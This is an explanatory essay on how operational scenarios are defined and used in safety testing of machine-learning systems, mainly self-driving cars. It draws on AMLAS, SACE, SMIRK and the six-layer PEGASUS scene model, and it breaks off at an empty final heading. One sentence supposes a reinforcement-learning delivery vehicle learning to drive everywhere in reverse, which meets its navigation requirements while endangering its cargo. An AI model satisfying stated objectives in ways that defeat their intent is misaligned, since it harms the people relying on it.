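# Operational scenarios in machine-learning safety testing: how the sets are defined and what they miss

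## What is an operational scenario, and what is it for?

An operational scenario describes a sequence of events in which a system interacts with its surroundings and its users. Engineers write such scenarios for many kinds of products. In machine-learning safety testing, developers run the finished system through a set of scenarios before release and compare its behaviour with the safety requirements. Most established practice comes from automated driving, though guidance for other fields uses the same idea.

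### One car and its safety case

As a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its camera films the road and a neural network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person in the picture. Other software uses the boxes to work out where people are and whether to brake. The network is a machine-learning component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers gave it many labelled pictures and adjusted it until its boxes matched the labels. Much of the rest of the car may be ordinary software and hardware.

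A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the car heading for an occupied crossing without slowing. Safety engineers work backwards from the hazard to the network outputs that could contribute to it, for instance a missing or misplaced box. They then write safety requirements, which specify what the system must or must not do to keep the hazard acceptably unlikely or mild.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example requirement for a car almost exactly like this one. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a six-stage process for building the safety argument for a machine-learning component while its developers build the component. In the example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.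 The network outputs boxes in pixels, so engineers have to translate the requirement into criteria for that output. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. The detector must also register the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across the range of lighting the car will meet in use.

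That range of lighting belongs to the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its makers intend it to operate, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. If they intend it for daylight only, they don't need evidence about how it drives at midnight, but they need a light sensor and a plan for dusk, such as handing control back to a human driver. The safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

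### Why the choice of situations matters so much

A tester can usually check ordinary software against a detailed specification, clause by clause. The specification of a braking controller, for example, might fix the braking force for each combination of speed and distance. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. Developers of machine learning replace detailed specifications with representative data sets, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS. The car does have requirements, including the 0.93 accuracy figure, but it has no detailed specification of how the network should get from pixels to boxes.

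Hawkins and colleagues accept that much of the appeal of machine learning is that requirements can be left implicit in the data. But they worry that for rare events such as accidents, implicit requirements give a developer little to build or test against. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend the component to do and what the explicit requirements state. They argue that on a public road, even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise, and a complete set is harder still. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the problem a "specification bottleneck", with safety requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations.

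A formula from requirements engineering helps to locate the difficulty. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from the computer scientists Zave and Jackson and applies it to a pedestrian crossing:

$$D, S \models R$$

If the assumptions $D$ about the world hold, and the machine meets its specification $S$, then the requirement $R$ follows. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, $R$ is that pedestrians can cross safely, $S$ is that the system consistently detects the crossing and brakes appropriately, and $D$ is that the crossing is visible. Snow over the markings breaks $D$, and then $R$ can fail even though $S$ looks correct. With a learned component, part of $D$ is implicit, including the assumption that the road resembles the training data in every respect that matters to the network, and nobody has a list of those respects.

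So testers have to probe the assumptions from outside, by putting the system into situations and watching what it does. Their evidence covers only the situations they picked, unless they can give an argument for extending it to others.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the choice of scenarios changes whether a system meets its requirements. The researchers trained a simulated delivery vehicle by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Over 500 trials with random starting positions, it met both requirements, succeeding 60.8% of the time and averaging 15.51 steps in unsafe zones. When the testers started the same vehicle close to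 an obstacle in 250 further trials, it failed both, succeeding 57.6% of the time and averaging 23.48 steps in unsafe zones.

### The definition and its conditions

Hawkins and colleagues take their definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard on requirements engineering. An operational scenario is a "description of an imagined sequence of events" that includes the product's interaction with its environment and users, as well as interaction among its own components. A driving scenario with a pedestrian therefore also includes the signals passed between the car's detector, planner and brakes.

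The guidance then sets three conditions. The scenarios must represent real ones that the system may encounter in operation, be meaningful with respect to its safety requirements, and be possible during its life. An engineer imagines the sequence of events, but it has to represent something that can actually happen on the road. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van meets all three conditions. A passenger changing the radio station is real but probably irrelevant to the safety requirements. The third condition arguably extends well past release, since a car's life includes worn brakes and a scratched lens.

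For a self-driving car, the examples in the guidance are changing lanes on a motorway, navigating a roundabout and stopping at a red light. These are names of manoeuvres. They contain no other road users and no order of events, and in a stricter vocabulary they are closer to use cases. Four terms need keeping apart:

| Term | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A snapshot of the environment and everything in it at one moment | Light rain; the car is 50 m away; a van stands by the kerb with a child behind it |
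| Operational scenario | A sequence of events in which the system interacts with its environment and users | The child steps out, sees the car, hesitates and runs back |
| Use case | A job that people want the system to do, with its limits; it usually contains many scenarios | Carry a passenger across town by day, giving way at crossings |
| Test case | A scenario with a value for every variable, together with a criterion for passing | The child steps out at 1.5 m/s when the car is 30 m away at 40 km/h; the car passes if it stops at least 1 m short |

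### Testing a model on data, testing a system in scenarios

AMLAS has two separate rounds of testing late in the process. In Stage 5, people independent of the development team run the trained model on data that the team has never had access to, and measure how often its outputs are right. In the car example, the model takes in pictures and outputs boxes. Its output for one picture does not affect the next, and no braking takes place. In Stage 6, the model runs inside the complete system, where a late detection leads to late braking and a different view a moment later.

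The best public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built for a driving simulator and published with its whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Together with a filter that rejects unfamiliar objects, the model met all its requirements on 208,884 verification images. It detected 94.4% of pedestrians within 80 metres, where the requirement was 93%, and missed 3.2% within 50 metres, where the limit was 7%.

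Borg and colleagues then ran the integrated system through 38 operational scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with simple shapes such as cones, for which it should not brake. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it detected the person at the first possible frame and braked at once, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.11 m/s before impact. Because perception worked perfectly in both, testing it on images would not have revealed these collisions.

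These two runs also show why a scenario differs from a test case. Both passed because the criterion for the pedestrian tests was that SMIRK begins emergency braking. If the criterion had been "no collision", the same runs would have failed.

A model's error may also have no effect on what the system does. In the image tests, a predicted box counted as a false positive if its overlap with the true box was less than half the total area the two boxes covered. One false positive was a box drawn round a real pedestrian but much too large. If that person had been in the car's path, braking would have been the right response. A system can also be designed to compensate for its model's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that takes the majority result over several camera frames, so that one bad frame does no harm.

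This is the argument for testing the whole system, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that many earlier approaches have drawn criticism for stress-testing single components instead. Testing the whole system requires much more description, because testers need parameters for the system, its environment, its tasks and its expected behaviour.

### Stage 6 and the missing justification

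In Stage 6 of the 2021 guidance, engineers first connect the model to its sensors and the rest of the car, arrange to monitor the assumptions behind it (daylight, say), and keep a log of the erroneous outputs they expect, so that the design can tolerate them. The operational scenarios are an input to the testing that follows, along with the safety requirements, the trained model and the descriptions of the system and its environment. The team runs the integrated system through the scenarios in simulation, with real hardware in the loop or in a controlled trial, and assesses the results against the safety requirements.

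Finally, the team writes up the argument, using a template of linked claims. The top claim is that the component still meets the safety requirements allocated to it once it is part of the deployed system. One branch concerns later operation. The other, G6.2, concerns integration and rests on the system satisfying the requirements when the team runs the defined set of scenarios. The team must also justify, in J6.1, that these scenarios are sufficient. If the tests used a simulator, the team must show that the simulation represents the real system well enough.

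J6.1 matters because a car can pass every scenario in a set that leaves out children, and G6.2 would look as well supported on paper as if the set had included them. Yet the guidance has only two sentences on this justification. One requires it, and the other adds that it should explain how the team identified the scenarios so that they represent "real scenarios of interest". The guidance gives no method for finding scenarios, no test for whether there are enough, and no example of a good justification. No earlier stage produces the scenario set either.

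Some of this brevity is fair, since guidance meant for both hospitals and motorways can hardly list the scenarios for each. But the stage on training data is just as general and far more detailed. Developers must write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, justify those requirements in a separate report, and validate the data against them. A team looking for the same help with scenarios has to improvise. Borg and colleagues wrote that their set must represent the diversity of real scenarios, but decided to define only scenarios they could script in their simulator. That was sensible for a system that exists only in the simulator, but for a real car it would leave out any real scenario that the simulator could not reproduce.

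### What changed in 2025

In the journal version, Paterson and colleagues (the same six people as in 2021) reorganised the last stage and replaced the separate scenario document with a deployment assumptions log and an integration test plan. The log records what the developers assumed about hardware, software libraries, sensors and likely inputs. The plan must list the tests and expected outcomes and justify that the tests suffice. It therefore partly replaces J6.1, but its tests have the narrower purpose of checking whether the model still performs as it did before integration.

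In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. Its developers used one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores the network's numbers at lower precision. The integration test reruns the verification activities on the car's hardware to check that the loss of precision has not broken the safety requirements, so it again tests a model on data, but on a different computer. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside the scope of AMLAS. Operational scenarios remain only in Stage 2, where they are run in a simulator to check that the requirements themselves make sense.

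Some of York's work still uses operational scenarios. Imrie and colleagues, including Hawkins, kept them as an input to Stage 6 in July 2025. They give a good reason for this. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would satisfy the navigation requirements but could endanger the goods on board. Only a scenario that follows the whole delivery would catch that. They write only that such scenarios "are conceived", without explaining where they come from.

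A team can therefore follow either version faithfully and still have to get its scenarios from elsewhere. The 2021 version treats them as an input that someone else has presumably prepared. The 2025 version leaves all system-level testing to other guidance, chiefly SACE (York's companion process for complete autonomous systems) and industry standards such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

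## How do analysts build a set of scenarios?

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), York's guidance for complete autonomous systems, devotes a separate four-step stage to the scenario set. Analysts state what the system does on its own, define the conditions in which it will do so, identify the scenarios that can arise in those conditions, and write an argument that this work is adequate. They validate the conditions and scenarios along the way and return to earlier steps whenever a later one reveals something new.

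### From capabilities to scenarios

Analysts first define what the system will do on its own, which limits the scenarios they have to consider. One SACE example is a robot that delivers small packages around an office but cannot load or unload them. A person does that, so the analysts don't need scenarios in which the robot grips a package. For a car, this step establishes whether it drives itself only in traffic jams or all the way across town.

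Analysts next define the ODD, which SACE calls the operational domain model. They list the things in the surroundings that the system may interact with, including those unrelated to its task. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need to use a fire door, but it can still block one.

Analysts then identify the scenarios that can occur within the ODD. Each scenario description covers the system, its activities or goals, the static surroundings and anything that moves or changes. In the office, a robot and a member of staff might approach the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions. In the next stage of SACE, analysts examine the decisions the system makes in such scenarios.

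A diagram in the guidance shows how analysts can miss scenarios. Its outer area represents every scenario possible in the real world, and a boundary inside it marks the ODD. Within that boundary, a green area holds the scenarios analysts have identified and a red area holds those they have not. A scenario in the red area may be harmless, but if it is hazardous, nobody has assessed it and the design contains no measure against it. Analysts can shrink the red area by identifying more scenarios. Developers can also shrink it by narrowing the ODD, for instance by keeping the car off unlit roads, but this makes the car less useful.

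Hawkins and colleagues suggest three ways to validate the list. People with different kinds of experience review it, which is easier if every scenario follows a fixed format. Simulations of the scenarios help the reviewers picture the same events. Finally, analysts compare the list with data from systems in operation to see whether it includes every situation those systems encountered.

The comparison with field data is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on somebody's imagination. It is also the hardest to do before release, because the new system has no service record. A developer has to use data from test vehicles, an earlier product or human drivers, all of which differ from the new system.

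The template for the safety argument includes the claim that the relevant scenarios "are completely and correctly identified", which these checks cannot establish. The same guidance says that nobody can list every relevant scenario for a place like an urban street. In practice, a team has to explain why its set is complete enough. The guidance still improves on the two sentences in AMLAS, because the team at least knows what kind of evidence to collect.

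### How much detail to include

An ODD for an office robot might list "door". Some robots navigate by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and LiDAR may fail to detect a door made of translucent material. Analysts who wrote only "door" would miss this hazard, so Hawkins and colleagues want the ODD to specify the material as well. Similarly, an ODD for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area might list "people", but it needs to list children and adults separately because they differ in ways that affect safety.

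Adding every attribute would make the analysis impossible to finish. Twenty attributes with two values each give more than a million combinations. There is no general rule for where to stop, and the right stopping point for the shuttle bus may be wrong for a lorry on a motorway.

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose starting with very little detail and adding more only when safety analysis shows that it's needed. An analyst who tries to catalogue every object from the start, with its size, colour and texture, ends up with what they call a "state explosion". Developers may then build in abilities the system doesn't need. Rain, for example, is a detail that can wait. It may matter because it makes the floor or road slippery, or because it obscures a lens, and the analyst can't tell which until the designers have chosen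 the tyres and the camera.

The team tried the method on a delivery robot at their university. Their first model of the building contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. A safety analysis then identified static objects that the available sensors might have difficulty detecting, and the team added three of them to the model: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests under different lighting, no single sensor detected all three in every condition. The team used this result to write a requirement specifying which sensors must be working when there is no light.

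I would expect this approach to save a great deal of work, but it has a weak point.

 

In the safety analysis, analysts take each element in the model and ask what happens if it deviates, so they cannot examine an attribute that nobody has modelled. The team identified the transparent container because people on it knew how such sensors fail. Osborne and Hawkins note that they have tried the method on only one system.

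### Where the scenarios come from

*Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) surveyed practitioners and found that 80% based test scenarios on common real-world driving scenes, 57% on driving experience, 40% on traffic law and 23% on accident reports. Song et al. (2023) explain the reasoning behind such choices in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*. They interviewed 13 practitioners at seven companies in 2022 and found that people still selected most test scenarios by hand.

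Expert knowledge is the quickest source of scenarios. Experts know where the sensors are weak and where the operational design domain (ODD) ends, and can write scenarios around both. One interviewee called this a good foundation that "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Another pointed out that engineers don't know everything about real traffic and that their sense of risk is personal. Scenario sets built this way are most likely to miss events that none of the experts has encountered.

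The interviewees disagreed about whether experts alone might be enough to build the scenario set for a small, confined ODD. One thought so, provided the system had a safe fallback for anything unforeseen. Another replied that nobody could list every hazardous event even there, and gave the example of a wheel flying off a vehicle. The second view of the list seems more accurate, because an object like that can enter a confined area from outside. The fallback is still worth having, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the specific hazard.

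Analysts can also start from a list of driving competencies, such as the one published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its entries include following another car, responding to stopped vehicles and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks. Such a list helps analysts notice when they have forgotten a whole skill. But an entry like "yield to pedestrians" doesn't specify the car's speed, the weather or whether a van is parked nearby. Hawkins's *Defining operating scenarios*, from York's advice for road vehicles, reports that NHTSA considers these competencies necessary but by no means sufficient. It adds that scenarios should cover unexpected but predictable problems, such as impaired vision or weakened brakes.

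Analysts can draw scenarios from accident databases, which record events that caused harm. The Swedish "Moose Test", in which a car swerves round a sudden obstacle, became a standard test after cars overturned in such swerves. One of Song et al.'s interviewees described two problems with accident data. Many accidents involve drunk or speeding drivers, and a self-driving car should never reproduce those accidents. People also often see trouble coming and avoid it, so the databases omit situations that a machine might not have handled.

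Software can now automate much of the process of turning crash reports into tests. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a language model that takes the written summary and sketch of a crash and produces a simulator scenario with many random variations. The variations make each report far more useful, but the method cannot recover near misses that nobody reported.

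Recorded driving captures ordinary traffic as well as crashes. One company in the interviews collected hundreds of thousands of kilometres of it to test an emergency braking system. Engineers searched the recordings for moments when the system braked fully without cause, and turned them into tests. Collecting and labelling the data is expensive, and it still contains few rare events. The recordings also depend on the vehicle's sensors, so a company that changes its sensors may have to collect new recordings. Some interviewees favoured running a new system in "shadow" mode, where it receives the sensor data and makes decisions but doesn't control the car.

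Because of these gaps, no single source is enough. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that expert knowledge and recorded data are both needed, since each makes up for limits in the other.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write many scenarios, but they tend to be similar to one another and unrepresentative of real traffic. In *TrafficAlign*, Tu, Niu and Zhang (2026) tried to correct this with 261 driving videos from six regions, including Los Angeles, Yellowstone and Switzerland. They took one frame every 15 seconds and had a model describe the road, the weather and the road users. Software checked the descriptions for missing information, and the researchers trained a small language model on those that passed.

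The researchers ran the resulting scenarios in a simulator with three driving models. The average collision rate was between 85.2% and 93.3%, depending on the region, compared with 82.5% for ChatScene, the strongest earlier method. When they trained the driving models further on such scenarios, collisions fell by 36.1%.

These scenarios are clearly useful for finding and fixing faults, but they are weaker evidence about real traffic. Each description comes from a single frame (a scene), so the language model has to guess how everyone moves next. A driving model that crashes in nine scenarios out of ten is far from ready for release, and a better one might handle the same scenarios easily.

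In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, researchers at York aimed instead to find situations in which a system fails, using language models to search for them. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model proposed a layout, a second criticised it, and the first revised it. A simulator then ran the robot through the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached less than 75% of the tiles, the program prompted the models for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted them for something new. The whole loop ran on a laptop.

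The researchers compared 512 scenarios generated by language models with 512 from each of two random generators. One generator placed between one and ten obstacles, and the other between five and ten. The language models' scenarios led to more failed runs and collisions. They also covered a narrower range of layouts, with obstacles mostly along eight directions from the centre and often in walls, arcs or circles. The researchers therefore recommend using language models to supplement random generation.

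Crowding could explain at least some of the extra failures, because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and a crowded room is harder to cross. The study did not include a random generator that always used the maximum, which would have shown how much the models' placement added. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, so failures in those lie outside the conditions the robot was supposed to handle.

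The written descriptions need checking too, because the researchers use them to work out what causes failures. One revised scenario was described as having a clearer path from the start and better reliability. Collisions did fall, from 144 to 89 over 50 runs, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs, up from two. Both language models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these results don't show the limits of larger ones.

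### Six layers of a road scene

Whatever the source, analysts need a consistent way to describe what is on the road. Many use a six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving. The model grew out of an earlier four-layer version. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to towns, where there is far more beside the road.

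| Layer | What it holds | At a pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Roads, permanent markings and signs | A two-lane street with a marked crossing |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps | Shops and lamp posts |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Snow lying over the markings |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Anything that moves or could move | The car, a pedestrian, a parked van |
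| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, weather, wet or icy surfaces | Dusk and light rain |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, the state of traffic lights | A warning sent by another car |

Scholtes and colleagues compare the first three layers to the board in a board game and the fourth to the pieces. An object can change layers. A tree beside the road belongs to layer 2, but it moves to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies across the road. Analysts can work through the layers in turn to check what they have left out of each. They can also drop layers that a test doesn't need, such as the weather when they are testing only the software that plans the car's path.

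The model deliberately leaves out two things that matter at a crossing. It includes only what an observer could physically see or measure, so it omits a pedestrian's intention to cross. It also omits who can see whom. The van may hide the pedestrian from the car but not from a cyclist, and analysts have to work that out from everyone's position. The layers don't determine how detailed a scenario should be either, so analysts can list "pedestrian" in layer 4 without considering children.

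Analysts can also use a layered description to measure how repetitive a set of generated scenarios is. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025) use a five-layer version in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*. Their diversity score measures how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another, and their originality score compares the set with real scenarios. Neither score reflects differences that the description leaves out.

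### From words to numbers

Experts discuss scenarios in words, but a simulator needs exact values. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes a scenario at three levels to meet both needs.

A functional scenario is described in words from an agreed vocabulary. For example, a car follows a truck around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. Analysts can also specify how likely each value is and how the variables depend on one another. A concrete scenario gives every variable a single value.

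A mistake in a scenario's written description carries through to all the numerical values based on it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) contains two functional scenarios that differ only in where a pedestrian crosses the road, either on a marked crossing or between the crossing and the approaching car. An analyst who writes "a pedestrian crosses near the crossing" merges the two, although traffic law may treat them differently.

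Analysts also need to choose the values in a scenario carefully. SACE's main driving example comes from *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020). A car and a pedestrian approach a crossing without signals, and the pedestrian has priority. In the original scenario, the car brakes from 8 m/s to a stop in four seconds, waits three seconds while the pedestrian crosses, and drives on. For the test version, de Gelder and colleagues remove the car's actions, because the test is meant to show what the car does. The car starts 60 metres away at 8 m/s, with the goal of reaching a point beyond the crossing. The pedestrian starts walking at 1 m/s when the car is 2.5 seconds from the crossing.

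With these values, a car that ignored the pedestrian would not hit anyone. The pedestrian starts six metres from the centre of the road and needs about 3.6 seconds to reach the side of the car's path. A car still travelling at 8 m/s would have gone by before then. It would have failed to give way, but a tester who checked only for collisions would have passed it.

### A worked example: the crossing without signals

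Suppose a car drives itself through a town, with no human ready to take over. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers streets with speeds up to 50 km/h, day and night, in anything from dry weather to heavy rain. In one functional scenario, the car nears a crossing without signals as a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

For the logical scenario, the analysts choose five variables and give each a range. They then pick four values from each range:

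| Variable | Range | Four values |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed at the start | 20–50 km/h | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Walking speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Distance from the car to the crossing when the pedestrian becomes visible | 10–50 m | 10, 20, 30, 50 |
| Light | 0.1–10,000 lux | Unlit night (0.1), street lamps (10), dusk (100), daylight (10,000) |
| Rain | 0–10 mm per hour | None (0), light (1), moderate (4), heavy (10) |

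The two speeds describe objects in layer 4, and light and rain belong to layer 5. The distance comes from the positions of the car, the van and the pedestrian when the van stops blocking the car's view of the pedestrian, which may be well before the car's detector registers anyone. If the analysts used the point of detection instead, the scenario would depend on the performance of the car it is supposed to test.

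In the notation of *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), $\mathcal{C}_L$ is the set of all concrete scenarios that come from a logical scenario $L$. Here that set is infinite, because a speed can take any value in its range. The chosen values form a finite grid $G$ within it:

$$G \subset \mathcal{C}_L, \qquad |G| = 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 4^5 = 1{,}024$$

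In one of these 1,024 concrete scenarios, the car starts at 40 km/h, at dusk and in light rain. The pedestrian appears when the car is 30 metres from the crossing, and walks at 1.5 m/s. For the test case, the testers might require the car to stop at least one metre short of the pedestrian's path.

Everything outside the five variables is the same in every scenario. The pedestrian is always a lone adult who crosses at a steady speed, so none of the 1,024 scenarios includes a child who sees the car, hesitates and runs back. Adding a sixth variable for adult or child would double the number of scenarios to 2,048, and representing the hesitation would require further variables.

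The analysts also have to decide where each run begins. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop when it brakes hard (at 8 m/s²). If it is still travelling at that speed when the pedestrian appears ten metres ahead, it cannot stop in time, however good its detector is. This combination of speed and distance occurs in 64 of the 1,024 scenarios. A careful driver would slow down on seeing a van beside a crossing. To give the car the chance to do the same, the analysts start every run 80 metres before the crossing and let the car choose its speed from there.

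## What makes a scenario meaningful for a safety requirement?

Crossing scenarios can reveal very little about the car when it has no room to stop or when stopping is too easy. For example, a car travelling at 20 km/h when the pedestrian appears 50 metres ahead could react eight seconds late and still stop in time. The 2021 AMLAS guidance requires scenarios to be meaningful with respect to the safety requirements, but it doesn't explain how to tell which ones are.

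No single source supplies such a test, but several supply parts of one. Put together, they suggest three conditions.

A scenario is meaningful for a safety requirement only if the hazard that the requirement addresses can arise in it. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo does not test the case where two cars approach from opposite directions and both turn right, because their paths never cross (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

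The learned component's output must also be able to change the outcome. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that missing a pedestrian may pose negligible risk if the pedestrian is on the pavement, but could be catastrophic if the pedestrian is in the car's path.

Finally, testers need a stated criterion that separates safe behaviour from unsafe. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing anything, a test that a reckless car would also pass.

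### Finding the decisions that can cause harm

In the second stage of SACE, analysts look for hazards, starting from the scenarios they listed in the first. Hawkins and colleagues have them decide where each scenario starts and ends, then write down the steps in between. Some steps are "understanding points", where the system needs a fact about its surroundings, which the analysts phrase as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in the robot's planned path. Others are "decision points", where the system chooses what to do, such as slowing down. The analysts also mark every step that may involve something in the ODD.

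They then take each decision point and list what might be true of the world, what the system might believe and what it could do. For each combination, they work out what would happen. This is the published extract for a robot that may have an object in its path, rearranged:

| Object in path? | Robot believes there is one? | Continue at same speed | Continue more slowly | Change path | Stop and wait |
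|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | Not possible | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Safe | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A robot that continues at the same speed hits the object whether it failed to detect it or detected it and chose badly. Hawkins and colleagues therefore leave the robot's belief out of the description of a hazardous scenario and treat it as a possible cause. Their description has three parts:

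| Part | Robot | Car at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating scenario | The robot is following a planned path | The car is approaching a crossing |
| State of the environment | A static object is in the path | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
| Decision | The robot keeps its speed and direction | The car does not slow down |

The robot example comes from the guidance, and the crossing example follows the same pattern. A tester can set up the first two parts and check whether the system does the third.

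The system's belief also helps engineers work out which component to fix. In another SACE example, an insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keeps the infusion rate the same. This could harm the patient, and a more accurate sensor wouldn't prevent it. False alarms can be dangerous too. If a car wrongly detects a cyclist on a roundabout, it may stop unnecessarily and the car behind may hit it.

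The analysts can also assess how severe each outcome would be. A robot that bumps into an adult may cause a bruise, but the same impact could break a small child's bones. A wet floor could make either collision worse because the robot's wheels may slip when it brakes.

The yes-or-no beliefs keep the table short but leave out some errors. A robot may detect an object but estimate its position half a metre too far to one side. It could then change path, which the table lists as safe, and still hit the object. For a learned component that estimates positions, analysts would need to add such errors to the table.

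### From the whole car to one detector

In the next stage of SACE, engineers write safety requirements that address the hazardous scenarios. Each requirement describes how the whole system must behave. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. The engineers then divide each requirement among subsystems and components, checking at every level that they have preserved its intent.

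Deriving a component's safety requirements from those for the system is difficult when the component is a neural network. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to write requirements for a learned component or show that they follow from the system's requirements.

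Shahbeigi and colleagues worked through an example for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h). A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The main requirements are:

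| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception (network and tracker) | The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames; the tracker must not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking |
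| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910; precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995 |

If the tracker's estimate of the car's position is wrong for long enough, the controller may steer the car out of the lane. The position error therefore needs limits on its size and duration. When the network finds no markings, the tracker can extrapolate from earlier ones for a short time, so the number of consecutive frames without a detection also needs a limit.

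Shahbeigi and colleagues attach a written justification to each link between levels, so an engineer can trace a missed marking to the hazard it contributes to, and a tester can work downwards to see what a scenario needs. The limits of 0.94 seconds and 94 frames imply a camera rate of 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds. A scenario that tests the position requirement has to last longer than that, and it should include conditions that could mislead the network throughout, such as a long stretch of worn paint.

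### Misses that come in a row

The requirements for the trained model apply to its average performance over many images, while those for the detector and the perception system apply to consecutive frames. A model can therefore perform very well on average and still create the hazard by failing on several frames in a row.

At 100 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 360,000 frames. Suppose the network finds the markings in all but 94 consecutive frames. It is right more than 99.97% of the time, but it has exceeded the limit on consecutive misses, and the car has travelled 29 metres without a new detection.

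If misses were independent, such runs would almost never happen. A network that missed 9% of frames would have a chance of less than 10⁻⁹⁸ of missing any given 94 in a row. But neighbouring frames show almost the same stretch of road, so low sun or worn paint that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next. A majority vote over several frames, as in the AMLAS example, removes isolated errors but not long runs of them.

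Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for this when they set the accuracy figure. They assume that the longer a run of errors lasts, the more likely it is to continue, and calculate that accuracy would need to be at least 0.973. They settle on 0.889 after considering validation results and protections elsewhere in the system. They leave the full derivation to later work, which looks like the weakest step in their argument. Either figure is an average, so it can't limit how long a run of errors lasts.

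They also recognise that some failures are systematic, meaning that a particular input or a gap in the training data causes the network to fail every time. Even a high average accuracy does not protect against these failures, and they argue that developers must eliminate them before release. To find them, testers need to use scenarios with continuous driving and record the longest run of errors as well as the total number.

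### When nobody could have avoided the collision

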